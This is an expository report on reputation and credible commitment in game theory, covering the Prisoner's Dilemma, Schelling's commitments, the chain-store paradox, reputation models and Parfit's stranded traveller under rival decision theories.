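# Reputation and credible commitment when others can predict an agent or read its code

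## Acts, policies and what an observer can know

Reputation and credible commitment are topics in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Both concern what others expect of an agent, which may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. A bank lends to a customer because it expects him to repay. A firm stays out of a market because it expects the shop already there to start a price war. The bank and the firm are observers, meaning that how they treat the agent depends on what they expect it to do. The agent's outcome therefore depends both on what it does and on what observers expect it to do. An act that would benefit the agent can leave it worse off if observers expect it. For example, a customer who already has a loan might gain by keeping the money, but the bank would not have lent to him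 if it had foreseen this.

The standard model of this trouble is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

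In the one-shot version, the players meet once and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. This report uses the payoffs below, in points, from here on. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs have traditional names: the temptation to defect alone (T = 3), the reward for joint cooperation (R = 2), the punishment for joint defection (P = 0) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = −1). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. With these numbers, cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

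A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution for games, as Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). In this game, joint defection is the only equilibrium. From joint cooperation, either player gains by switching to defection (3 instead of 2). When only one player cooperates, that player gains by switching to defection (0 instead of −1). From joint defection, a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1. Joint defection leaves both players 2 points worse off than joint cooperation would.

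Neither player has to guess what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs, because defection earns 1 point more in either column. But the argument assumes that the other player's choice stays the same whatever the agent does or is disposed to do. That assumption may fail when the other player is an observer who knows something about the agent.

### Judging an act and judging a policy

Judging an act means taking the situation as given, including what others already expect, and asking which action has the best outcome for the agent. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. Judging a policy means counting all the consequences of having it, including how others behave because they expect the agent to follow it. An exception is a single departure from a policy, made because it has a better outcome in that case. Reputation here is the observer's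 belief about which policy the agent follows.

*Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) gives the example of a chain store that refuses a refund to a customer who returns an item after the deadline. Even if the customer has excellent reasons, the clerk says only that a refund is against the store's policy. The refusal may well be a mistake as an act, since the refund is cheap and the customer might have come back. It looks better as a policy, because many more customers would offer good reasons if the store granted refunds for them.

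Heller and Winter also use a small model to quantify the value of a policy. Chance picks one of two games with equal probability. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 9.5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. The second is identical except that a lone defector earns 8.5, so a player facing a cooperator does best to cooperate too. Players who judge each act separately will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 1. They can earn at most 9 in the other game, so they average at most 5. Players who ignore the difference between the games and cooperate in both earn 9 every time.

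A player who makes an exception by defecting only in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1 instead of 9. In this model each player sees, before play begins, which games the other tells apart, and in the cooperative equilibrium both players respond to any such distinction by defecting in both games. If the other player never noticed and kept cooperating, the exception would add half a point in half of the games, or a quarter of a point on average.

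Averaged over the two games, defecting against a cooperator earns exactly 9, the same as cooperating, so a player who does not distinguish the games has no reason to defect. If the Prisoner's Dilemma came up even slightly more often than the other game, defection would earn more on average and this equilibrium would disappear. The need for visibility carries over to other settings. Heller and Winter point out that if neither player can observe how the other groups the games, only the equilibria of act-by-act choice survive. The strategic gain from a rule therefore depends on someone else seeing it, though rules also save thought, which Heller and Winter consider arguably their main advantage.

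### Gaining by giving up an option

A commitment is a policy that the agent will follow even when departing from it would be to the agent's advantage. It is credible if the observer has good reason to believe that the agent will follow it. Credibility is difficult to achieve because the observer knows in advance that the agent would gain by departing.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this difficulty in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the buyer gains nothing by announcing that he will go no higher. But suppose he makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000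 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gets the price he wanted because the bet made him worse off at every higher price.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes commitment in general terms as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. Suppose Ben chooses first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ann sees his choice before she makes hers. Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben has done. Ben can work this out, so both defect and get 0. Now suppose Ann deposits 2 points with a third party and loses them if she defects after Ben has cooperated. If Ben cooperates, defecting would bring her 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating would bring her 2. Ben can work out that she would cooperate, so he expects 2 points from cooperating and 0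 from defecting. Both cooperate, and Ann gets her deposit back. She finishes with 2 points instead of 0, even though the arrangement lowered one of her payoffs and raised none.

The deposit works largely because it is conditional. If Ann had promised to cooperate no matter what, Ben would have defected, taking 3 and leaving her with −1. She needs a policy of cooperating if Ben cooperates and defecting if he defects. Schelling reached the same conclusion about a game with this structure. One player must be able to bind himself not to cheat so that the other can safely go first. If they have to move at the same time, both need enforceable promises.

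All this fails if Ben does not know about the deposit, because he then expects Ann to defect and defects himself. It also fails if he knows about it but suspects that the third party is Ann's cousin and will hand the money back. Ben need not be certain that Ann will keep her word. If he thinks she will with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) to him, which is more than 0 whenever p exceeds one third. A larger possible loss for Ben, or a smaller gain, would raise that threshold.

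A commitment works only if the other side knows about it. In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player generally wants to keep their strategy hidden. But Schelling observed that in games that mix conflict with common interest, a player who has bound themselves can gain from being found out. Ann, for example, wants Ben to read the terms of her deposit carefully.

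Schelling warned that any loophole the other party can see weakens a commitment, and noted that even the house buyer's bet with a third party has one. The seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet binds only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or persuade. Discretion also weakens a commitment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not yet fixed the base figures and would have to use judgment in fixing them, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement was hard to believe.

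The law offers stronger ways to make a commitment credible. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. This right helps a company borrow money, because a company that no one can sue has no way to assure a lender that it will repay.

### Record, prediction and inspection

Observers have three ways to learn about an agent, and each leaves something out.

The most familiar kind of evidence is the record, meaning the agent's past actions as far as the observer has seen them. A householder who asks the neighbours how a plumber treated them is consulting a record. It omits whatever nobody saw, and people behave differently when nobody is looking. *Why humans might help strangers* cites laboratory games in which people typically cooperated more in public than anonymously. Sometimes the conduct leaves no clear trace. An employer whose staff have agreed not to steal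 from the stockroom can count the missing goods, but goods go missing for other reasons too. A record also doesn't cover situations that have not yet come up. A plumber who is honest on principle and one who would cheat on a large enough job will have the same record until such a job arrives.

Prediction is a forecast of the agent's choice, made before the choice and right with some probability. A landlord who interviews a prospective tenant for ten minutes is trying to predict whether the tenant will pay the rent. There is some evidence that brief acquaintance helps. Heller and Winter cite an experiment by Israel and colleagues (2014) in which watching 30 seconds of conversation between players before a game allowed better predictions of their choices than random guessing. A forecaster who does better than chance may still be wrong much of the time. A correct forecast of one choice is also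 weak evidence of what the agent would do under other conditions, since the forecaster may not know which policy produced that choice.

With inspection, the observer reads the program, rule or written strategy that produces the agent's choices. A simple example is a shopper reading the returns policy on a receipt. The extreme case is a pair of computer programs that read each other's code before choosing, for which theorists have a separate concept, "program equilibrium". Inspection can cover situations that have never arisen, which a record of past choices cannot. But the observer may fail to work out what a long rule implies, the rule may leave room for judgment, and the shop's staff may not follow the policy printed on the receipt.

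How an observer learns about an agent also determines when an exception starts to harm the agent. An observer who relies on the agent's record can react only after the exception has happened and become known. One who predicts the agent's behavior may withhold trust beforehand, if the forecast includes the exception. One who inspects the agent's code can react to a clause that permits the exception, even if the occasion to use it never arises.

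When the penalty comes later, the agent has to weigh a gain now against future losses. Economists do this by discounting, which means multiplying a later payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each round of waiting. Two points two rounds away are therefore worth 2δ² now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes comments by Nash on Flood's experiment, in which he pointed out that the arithmetic is the same for a game with a fixed chance of ending after each round. So δ can represent either patience or the probability of another round.

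Suppose the two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agent's partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then never cooperates again. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once earns 3 and then 0 in every later round. Cooperation is worth more whenever δ is above one third. Schelling thought many agreements hold for this reason, because cheating would destroy later agreements that both sides expect. He added that people can create future dealings where there would otherwise be none. For example, two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same can pay in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith.

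Three questions apply to any agent under observation, whether the observer has a record of its behavior, a forecast of it or the full text of the agent's rule. What makes the agent's commitment believable to that observer? When does a one-off exception that benefits the agent in the moment do it more harm than good, once the observer can see the exception as part of the agent's policy? And what happens to trust when the agent explores by taking an action that does not look best now, to learn what it yields?

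## The chain store that fights its first rivals

An observer who has only an agent's record must decide whether its past conduct predicts what it will do next. The standard case is a shop that starts a price war whenever a competitor opens nearby. The war costs the shop money, but it might be profitable overall if it frightened off other competitors. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, report that many economists thought such wars irrational and unlikely because of the losses. They cite government studies from the early twentieth century that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they concede it is hard to tell whether anyone in those cases cut prices to deter later entrants. They also suggest that fierce price wars against Maxwell House coffee may have helped keep Procter & Gamble's rival brand, Folger's, out of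 New York City.

### Why no rival believes the threat

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) studies this problem as a game. A chain store has a branch in each of several towns, and each town has one potential rival. The rivals decide in turn whether to open a shop, and each sees everything that happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or fight.

The payoffs here follow Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A rival that enters gains b if the store shares and b − 1 if it fights, where b lies between 0 and 1. The store earns a, which is more than 1, when the rival stays out. With b = 0.5 and a = 2, the payoffs in each town are:

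| | Rival | Store |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival enters, store shares** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rival enters, store fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose there are 20 towns. If fighting the first rival scared off the other 19, the store would finish with −1 + 19 × 2 = 37 points. If every rival entered and the store always shared, it would finish with 0. So fighting early on seems clearly better.

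In the last town, no rivals remain to deter, so the store does better to share the market, and the last rival enters because it knows this. In the second-last town, fighting would be worthwhile only if it kept the last rival out, but the last rival will enter whatever happens. So the store shares there too, and the second-last rival enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Milgrom and Roberts point out that, by this reasoning, even a rival who has watched the store fight every previous entrant should still expect it to share next time.

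In a 1974 working paper with the same title, Selten called the disagreement between this reasoning and plausible behavior "disturbing", and thought that explaining how people really behave would need a theory of limited rationality. Robert Rosenthal proposed instead that each player should assign probabilities to every later choice in the game. Kreps and Wilson credit him with first seeing that the model ignored how real rivals are never quite sure what kind of store they face.

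### A one-in-a-thousand doubt

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it gains from fighting and so always fights. Milgrom and Roberts instead assumed that rivals believe there is a small chance that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. Economists now call a player who sticks to a fixed strategy regardless of the payoff a commitment type. An ordinary store, with the payoffs in the table, knows that it is ordinary, but its rivals don't. The store's reputation is the probability p that rivals assign to it being tough.

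A rival that expects a fight with probability f gains b − f on average by entering, so it enters only if f is below b. In the last town, only a tough store would fight, because an ordinary one shares, so f equals p. The last rival therefore stays out if p is above b.

One town earlier, if p is below b, an ordinary store fights some of the time in equilibrium, just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's belief that the store is tough to exactly b. The last rival is then indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a, or one half, so on average the store regains the 1 point it lost by fighting. Always fighting is not an equilibrium, because a fight would then be equally likely from either type. The last rival would learn nothing from it and would enter anyway, so an ordinary store would lose 1 point for nothing. Never fighting is not an equilibrium either, because a single fight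 would then convince the last rival that the store was tough. The rival would stay out, and an ordinary store could gain 2 points by giving up 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the frequency. Since a tough store always fights, the belief after a fight is p/f. Setting this equal to b gives f = p/b. The second-last rival stays out if f is above b, that is, if p is above b². Repeating the step for earlier towns shows that with n rivals left, counting the one now deciding, an entrant would face a fight with probability p/bⁿ⁻¹ (or 1, if that is smaller), and it stays out if p exceeds bⁿ.

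Because bⁿ shrinks so quickly, a tiny doubt is enough. With b = 0.5 and a prior belief of 0.001:

| Rivals left | Belief needed to deter | Chance of a fight after entry | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0005 | 1 | stays out |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.51 | stays out |
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.26 | enters |

Kreps and Wilson also use b = 0.5 in their worked example. They note that with a one-in-a-thousand doubt and more than ten rivals left, the next rival stays out because the store would be certain to fight. This agrees with the table. With exactly ten rivals left, an ordinary store might not fight, but the chance of a fight is still just high enough to deter entry.

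When nine rivals are left, the next one enters, and an ordinary store shares the market about three times in four. If it shares, all later rivals know that it is ordinary, and it earns nothing more. If it fights, their belief that it is not ordinary rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 256. When a rival stays out, this belief doesn't change, because nobody sees what the store would have done.

In a chain of 100 towns, the first 91 rivals stay out because they aren't sure the store is ordinary. An ordinary store earns 182 points from those towns and, on average, nothing from the last nine. If rivals were sure it was ordinary, it would earn 0 from all 100.

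If a rival did enter with 50 more to come, making an exception and sharing that one market would save the store 1 point but lose it 82, because only an ordinary store ever shares. The store would lose just as much if it shared only as an experiment, to find out how profitable sharing was. The rivals have no motive to experiment, because each meets the store only once and only later rivals could use what it learned.

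An ordinary store must also be patient enough to fight. If it discounts later payoffs by a factor below 1/(a + 1), it shares the market at the first entry. With a = 2, this threshold is one third, the same as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an unforgiving partner.

Selten's result might still fail even if every rival knew that the store was ordinary. The economist Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that each rival might be unsure whether the others knew it too. Each would then fear that the store would fight to impress the others. The backward induction works only if the store's type is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

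Fights may also be rare in the markets where reputation works best. Milgrom and Roberts show that as the doubt shrinks towards zero, the chance of a fight also falls to zero, but the chance that the threat deters entry does not. A lack of price wars is therefore poor evidence that nobody fears one. Kreps and Wilson found more fighting when a single rival has many chances to enter and may itself be a tough type, one that gains from entering even when the store fights. Each side then has a reputation to protect and keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. Milgrom and Roberts thought the coffee wars came close to this.

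### What a patient player can secure

Kreps and Wilson's game has other equilibria, including some in which rivals take a fight as a sign of weakness. They ruled these out by assuming that a fight never makes a store look less tough than sharing would. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that holds in every Nash equilibrium of a game in which one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once.

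The long-lived player's Stackelberg payoff is what it would get if it could commit in advance to one action and its opponents then responded in their own best interest. For the chain store, that action is fighting, and the payoff is 2 per town. Suppose opponents assign any positive probability to the player being a type that always takes this action. Then in every Nash equilibrium, the player's average payoff is above a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

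The proof works by counting how often opponents can be wrong about a player who imitates the commitment type. In the chain store game, a rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 0.5. If the store then fights, the next rival's belief that it is tough at least doubles. Starting from 0.001, nine doublings bring the belief to 0.512, and a tenth would take it above 1, which is impossible. So a store that always fights will meet at most nine entrants, even if the game goes on forever. At worst, these are the first nine rivals, and the store gets −1 nine times and 2 in every later round. Its discounted average is then 3δ⁹ − 1 per round, or 1.74 when δ is 0.99 and 1.97 when δ is 0.999. An ordinary store could also always fight, so it gets at least this much in any equilibrium.

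*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) contrasts the bound with an earlier "folk theorem" for endless games with no doubt about types. Under that theorem, equilibria can give a patient player a wide range of payoffs, including poor ones that a small doubt about types would rule out.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell some of the player's strategies apart. If a rival stays out, for example, nobody learns whether the chain store would have fought. This does not hurt the store, which wanted the rival to stay out. An honest shop that customers avoid is worse off, because it loses both sales and the chance to show that it is honest.

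### When the record is noisy

So far every rival has seen exactly what the store did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) asked what happens when observers see only an imperfect sign of it. Their main example fits a restaurant whose diners can see whether a meal was good but not how hard the kitchen worked. A good meal is more likely if the kitchen works hard. With a trusting diner, the restaurant earns 2 if it works hard and 3 if it slacks. With a wary diner, it earns 0 if it works hard and 1 if it slacks. There is a small chance that the restaurant is a commitment type that always works hard.

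An ordinary restaurant cannot keep working hard indefinitely. If diners were sure that even an ordinary restaurant was working hard, they would blame a bad meal on luck and think no worse of the place, so the restaurant would have no reason to work hard. It must therefore slack at least some of the time. But then it serves bad meals slightly more often than the commitment type would, and over a long enough record diners learn which type it is. Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens almost surely in every Nash equilibrium, unless the commitment type's conduct would also be an equilibrium of the one-round game.

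Noise therefore changes how much one exception damages a reputation. When rivals see everything, sharing a market once ruins the store's reputation. After a long noisy record, one more bad meal hardly changes anyone's opinion of the restaurant, so it has reason to keep lapsing, and the lapses together destroy its reputation. Similarly, an experiment in the kitchen would do little damage to trust, provided it stayed rare.

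This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which has a counterpart for noisy records. The bound concerns the average payoff, as seen from the start, of a player who is patient enough given the opponents' initial doubt. Cripps and colleagues hold that patience and doubt fixed and look at the distant future, which counts for little in the average. A restaurant can profit greatly from a reputation that it eventually loses. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing the doubt, and cite models in which the player's type changes from time to time. A restaurant's type might change, for example, when new owners take over.

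### When looking good drives customers away

Reputation has helped the long-lived player in every case so far, at least for a while. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case in which reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In its example, a car mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, but the motorist cannot. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces the engine every time. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic did but not which ones the cars needed.

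Suppose motorists are so suspicious that one more engine replacement would drive them all away. An honest mechanic who cares enough about future business will then do a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. Motorists can foresee this, and they stay away because a mechanic who always does tune-ups is no use to them. Customers therefore stop coming at a lower level of suspicion. A mechanic who is one replacement short of that new level has the same reason to avoid replacing engines, so the argument repeats for lower and lower levels. If the mechanic is patient enough, even a small initial suspicion ends all business. Without the suspicion, an honest mechanic would do the right repair and everyone would gain.

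*When is Reputation Bad?*, a later paper on the same effect, finds that two features matter most. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to come must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. The chain store runs no such risk when it fights, because fighting is what a tough store does. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. One plausible reason is that a motorist who expects to need a mechanic again can gain by trying one out, whereas a one-time customer takes the risk and only others can use what they learn.

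Real customers reward experts for results they like. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. That gives inspectors a reason to pass cars that should fail. The finding supports the premise that experts gain by looking good, though the inspection market had not collapsed as the mechanic's does.

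### If rivals could read the store's policy

Now suppose that each rival could read the store's policy before deciding whether to enter, and that the store could not change it afterwards. The store would write "fight every entrant". Every rival would stay out, including the last one, and the store would earn 2 in every town. This would not depend on a long line of future rivals or on their doubt about the store's type, so even a store with a single branch could deter its only rival.

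A clause allowing the store to share the market in the last town is a mistake if the last rival can read it, because that rival will enter and the store will get 0 instead of 2. When rivals see only the store's record, an ordinary store loses nothing by sharing there, because no later rivals are left to learn from it.

Inspection would hurt a store whose policy was to do whatever paid best in each town as it came. Once this policy was common knowledge, rivals would lose the doubt that had deterred them, and Selten's backward induction would apply from the first town. The same would happen if the store could rewrite its policy after a rival entered, since rivals would know that it would then choose to share the market.

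A binding policy that customers could read would also help the restaurant and the mechanic. Diners would not have to judge the kitchen's effort from their meals. The mechanic could replace an engine that needed replacing without looking dishonest, as long as customers could trust that the mechanic followed the rule they had read.

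## The stranded traveller and the driver who can predict

The chain store's rivals could look at what it had done in earlier towns, but other observers meet an agent once, know nothing of its past, and have to predict a single choice. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines being a traveller whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers her a large reward if she will drive him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive.

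Parfit stipulates that the traveller never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying the driver will only cost him money, so he knows he would break his promise to pay, and she can tell. She drives on, and he spends the night in the desert. She would have taken him home if he had been someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

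Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide, at the roadside, to keep this promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveller knows that once he is home he will see no reason to pay, and resolving in the desert to pay won't change that.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a later version with higher stakes, in which the traveller is dying. The fare is $1,000, withdrawn from a cash machine in the city. Death is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy.

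### How accurate the driver must be

A much less accurate driver would do. Suppose rescue is worth V to the traveller, payment costs him c, and staying in the desert is worth 0. The driver gives him a lift only if she predicts that he will pay, and she is right with probability p whichever kind of traveller she meets. A traveller who would pay gets the lift with probability p and then hands over c, so he can expect p(V − c). One who would refuse gets it only when the driver is wrong, so he can expect (1 − p)V. Being a payer is better when

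p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, which means p > V/(2V − c).

With V = 1,000 and c = 100, the threshold is 1,000/1,900, or about 0.53.

| Driver's accuracy (p) | A payer expects | A refuser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 500 |
| 0.53 | 477 | 470 |
| 0.60 | 540 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 630 | 300 |
| 0.99 | 891 | 10 |

If the driver is only guessing, the traveller's character has no effect on whether she stops, and a traveller who would refuse to pay saves the fare. When the fare is small, the driver needs to predict only slightly better than chance for being willing to pay to be the better policy. The accuracy she needs rises with the fare c, to 0.67 when c is 500 and 0.91 when c is 900. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fare is so small compared with the value of the traveller's life that any accuracy above about 0.5003 is enough.

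The formula assumes that the driver misjudges payers and refusers equally often. A trusting driver who stops for nearly everyone may be right about most payers, but she also picks up most refusers. In general, being a payer is better only if payers get lifts at least V/(V − c) times as often as refusers, which is 1.11 times with these numbers.

The driver also has to predict whether the traveller will pay, which is harder than judging whether he is sincere. A traveller who sincerely believes in the desert that he will pay would pass a lie detector, even if he later changes his mind at the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that their travellers are clever enough to know what they will do on arrival. If travellers are less reflective, the driver must predict whether they will change their minds.

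Suppose the traveller means to pay unless there is a long queue at the cash machine. If the driver knows about the queue and can read him well, she won't stop, and he loses a ride worth 900 to him after the fare because he wanted to save 100. A traveller who wants to refuse just once, out of curiosity about what would happen, is no better off, because the driver has no more reason to stop for him than for a cheat.

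### How well people predict each other

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can commit people to acting against their immediate interests. A traveller who would feel worse about cheating his rescuer than about losing 100 will pay, even though nobody can make him. Guilt lowers his payoff from refusing, much as Ann's deposit with a third party lowered hers. But guilt helps him in the desert only if the driver can tell that he is prone to it. Frank therefore emphasized signs that are hard to fake, such as a blush. If cheats learned to produce the same signs, drivers could no longer rely on them.

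In 1993 Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested whether people can read each other this well. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The participants knew that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Each player would get $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $3 and the cooperator nothing. Anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem friendly. Each participant also predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than expected by chance.

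*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three further experiments of this type and pools them with the original and two other replications. It measures accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation when their partner goes on to cooperate, divided by the odds that they predict it when their partner goes on to defect. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

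Their first experiment, with 60 people in groups of three or four, gave a ratio of 0.90, so it found no ability. The second, with 84 people in groups of three, copied the 1993 design more closely and gave 2.19. The third, with 158 people, gave 4.00. Across all six studies the ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The results varied more between studies than chance alone would explain.

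If people make mistakes equally often in both directions, an odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60 percent, with a confidence interval from about 54 to 65 percent. Even the low end is just above the 53 percent that makes paying worthwhile when the fare is a tenth of the value of rescue. But Sparks and colleagues found that participants predicted cooperation too often, which helps refusers. A driver with the same odds ratio who stopped for 70 percent of refusers would stop for about 84 percent of payers. A payer could then expect about 750 and a refuser 700, so paying would still be better, but by much less.

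These figures come from students playing for a few dollars, and the new experiments did not screen out people who already knew each other. All six studies excluded participants who openly said they would defect, whom their partners always predicted correctly. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions tend to be worse when people judge from photographs or video, or when nobody expects a game to follow the conversation. The traveller's case is closer to the studies in which people predicted well, since he and the driver talk face to face and both know what is at stake. There is slight evidence in the pooled data that people did well mainly by spotting those who meant to defect, which is weaker support for Frank's theory that trustworthy people can make themselves known.

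### What to do once in the city

Suppose the driver believed the traveller, who is now standing at the cash machine. Decision theorists disagree about whether the traveller should pay because they disagree about which facts he should hold fixed while comparing his options.

In causal decision theory, an agent asks which act would cause the best outcome, and treats as fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The traveller has already had his ride. Paying now would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so he keeps the money.

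In evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. This can favour an act that causes nothing useful. For example, an evidential agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact psychological twin because her cooperation is good evidence that the twin is cooperating too. But an evidential traveller already knows that he is in the city. He would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer, so he too keeps the money. He would have chosen to pay if he had needed to decide before finding out whether the driver had stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in an equivalent puzzle an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, to avoid learning the fact that leads her to take the costly option.

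Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, whose followers ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that the same output occurs wherever that procedure or an accurate model of it runs. The driver predicted the traveller by modelling how he decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a decision procedure and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. When the traveller imagines his procedure producing a refusal to pay, he also imagines the driver foreseeing it and leaving him behind, so he pays.

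Travellers who follow causal or evidential decision theory can work out in the desert that they won't pay once they reach the city. They therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and a driver who predicts accurately will leave them in the desert.

Causal decision theorists agree that payers fare better, but they advise binding oneself beforehand. At the roadside, signing an enforceable contract or handing over a valuable watch as security would cause the driver to stop, so a causal agent would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to pay, it is also rational to be someone who predictably pays without being bound. Binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and a man dying in a desert may have neither a contract nor a watch. They also expect the correct theory of choice to endorse its own use. A causal agent, given the chance, would instead rewrite himself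 to stop following causal decision theory in future cases of this sort. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational.

Joyce has also argued, about the closely related Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone can always invent a situation that rewards bad reasoning. For example, a driver might rescue only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would start choosing alphabetically as a result. The driver in the desert, however, cares only whether the traveller will pay, not how he reasons, and he can meet that condition by paying.

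This is a good answer to the charge that the case is rigged, but it does not show that paying does the traveller any good once he is in the city. A causal theorist can accept every figure in the table above and still say that the table compares kinds of traveller, while the traveller at the cash machine has to choose an act. Functional decision theory also has an unsolved problem. If a fixed procedure produces a payment, it is logically impossible for it to produce a refusal, yet the traveller has to reason about what would follow if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with the causal one.

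### Gauthier's defence of paying

The philosopher David Gauthier had already defended paying on different grounds, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself on each occasion. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he would gain by cheating. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition they have. People therefore make agreements with constrained maximisers that they refuse to make with straightforward maximisers. Gauthier concluded that it is rational both to have the constrained disposition and to act on it.

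*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) illustrates the point with a story, adapted from David Hume, about two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return, but by the time his own crops are ready, the first farmer has already been helped. The first farmer is then in the same position as the traveller at the cash machine.

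How translucent people have to be depends on how many of them are constrained maximisers. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier (3, 2, 0 and −1) and suppose that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability s, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, he mistakes him for another constrained maximiser with probability m, and loses 1 point by cooperating. A constrained maximiser then averages 2rs − (1 − r)m and a straightforward one averages 3rm, so the constrained disposition does better when s/m is greater than 1 + 1/(2r). If half the population is constrained, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If only one person in ten is, they must do so more than six times as often.

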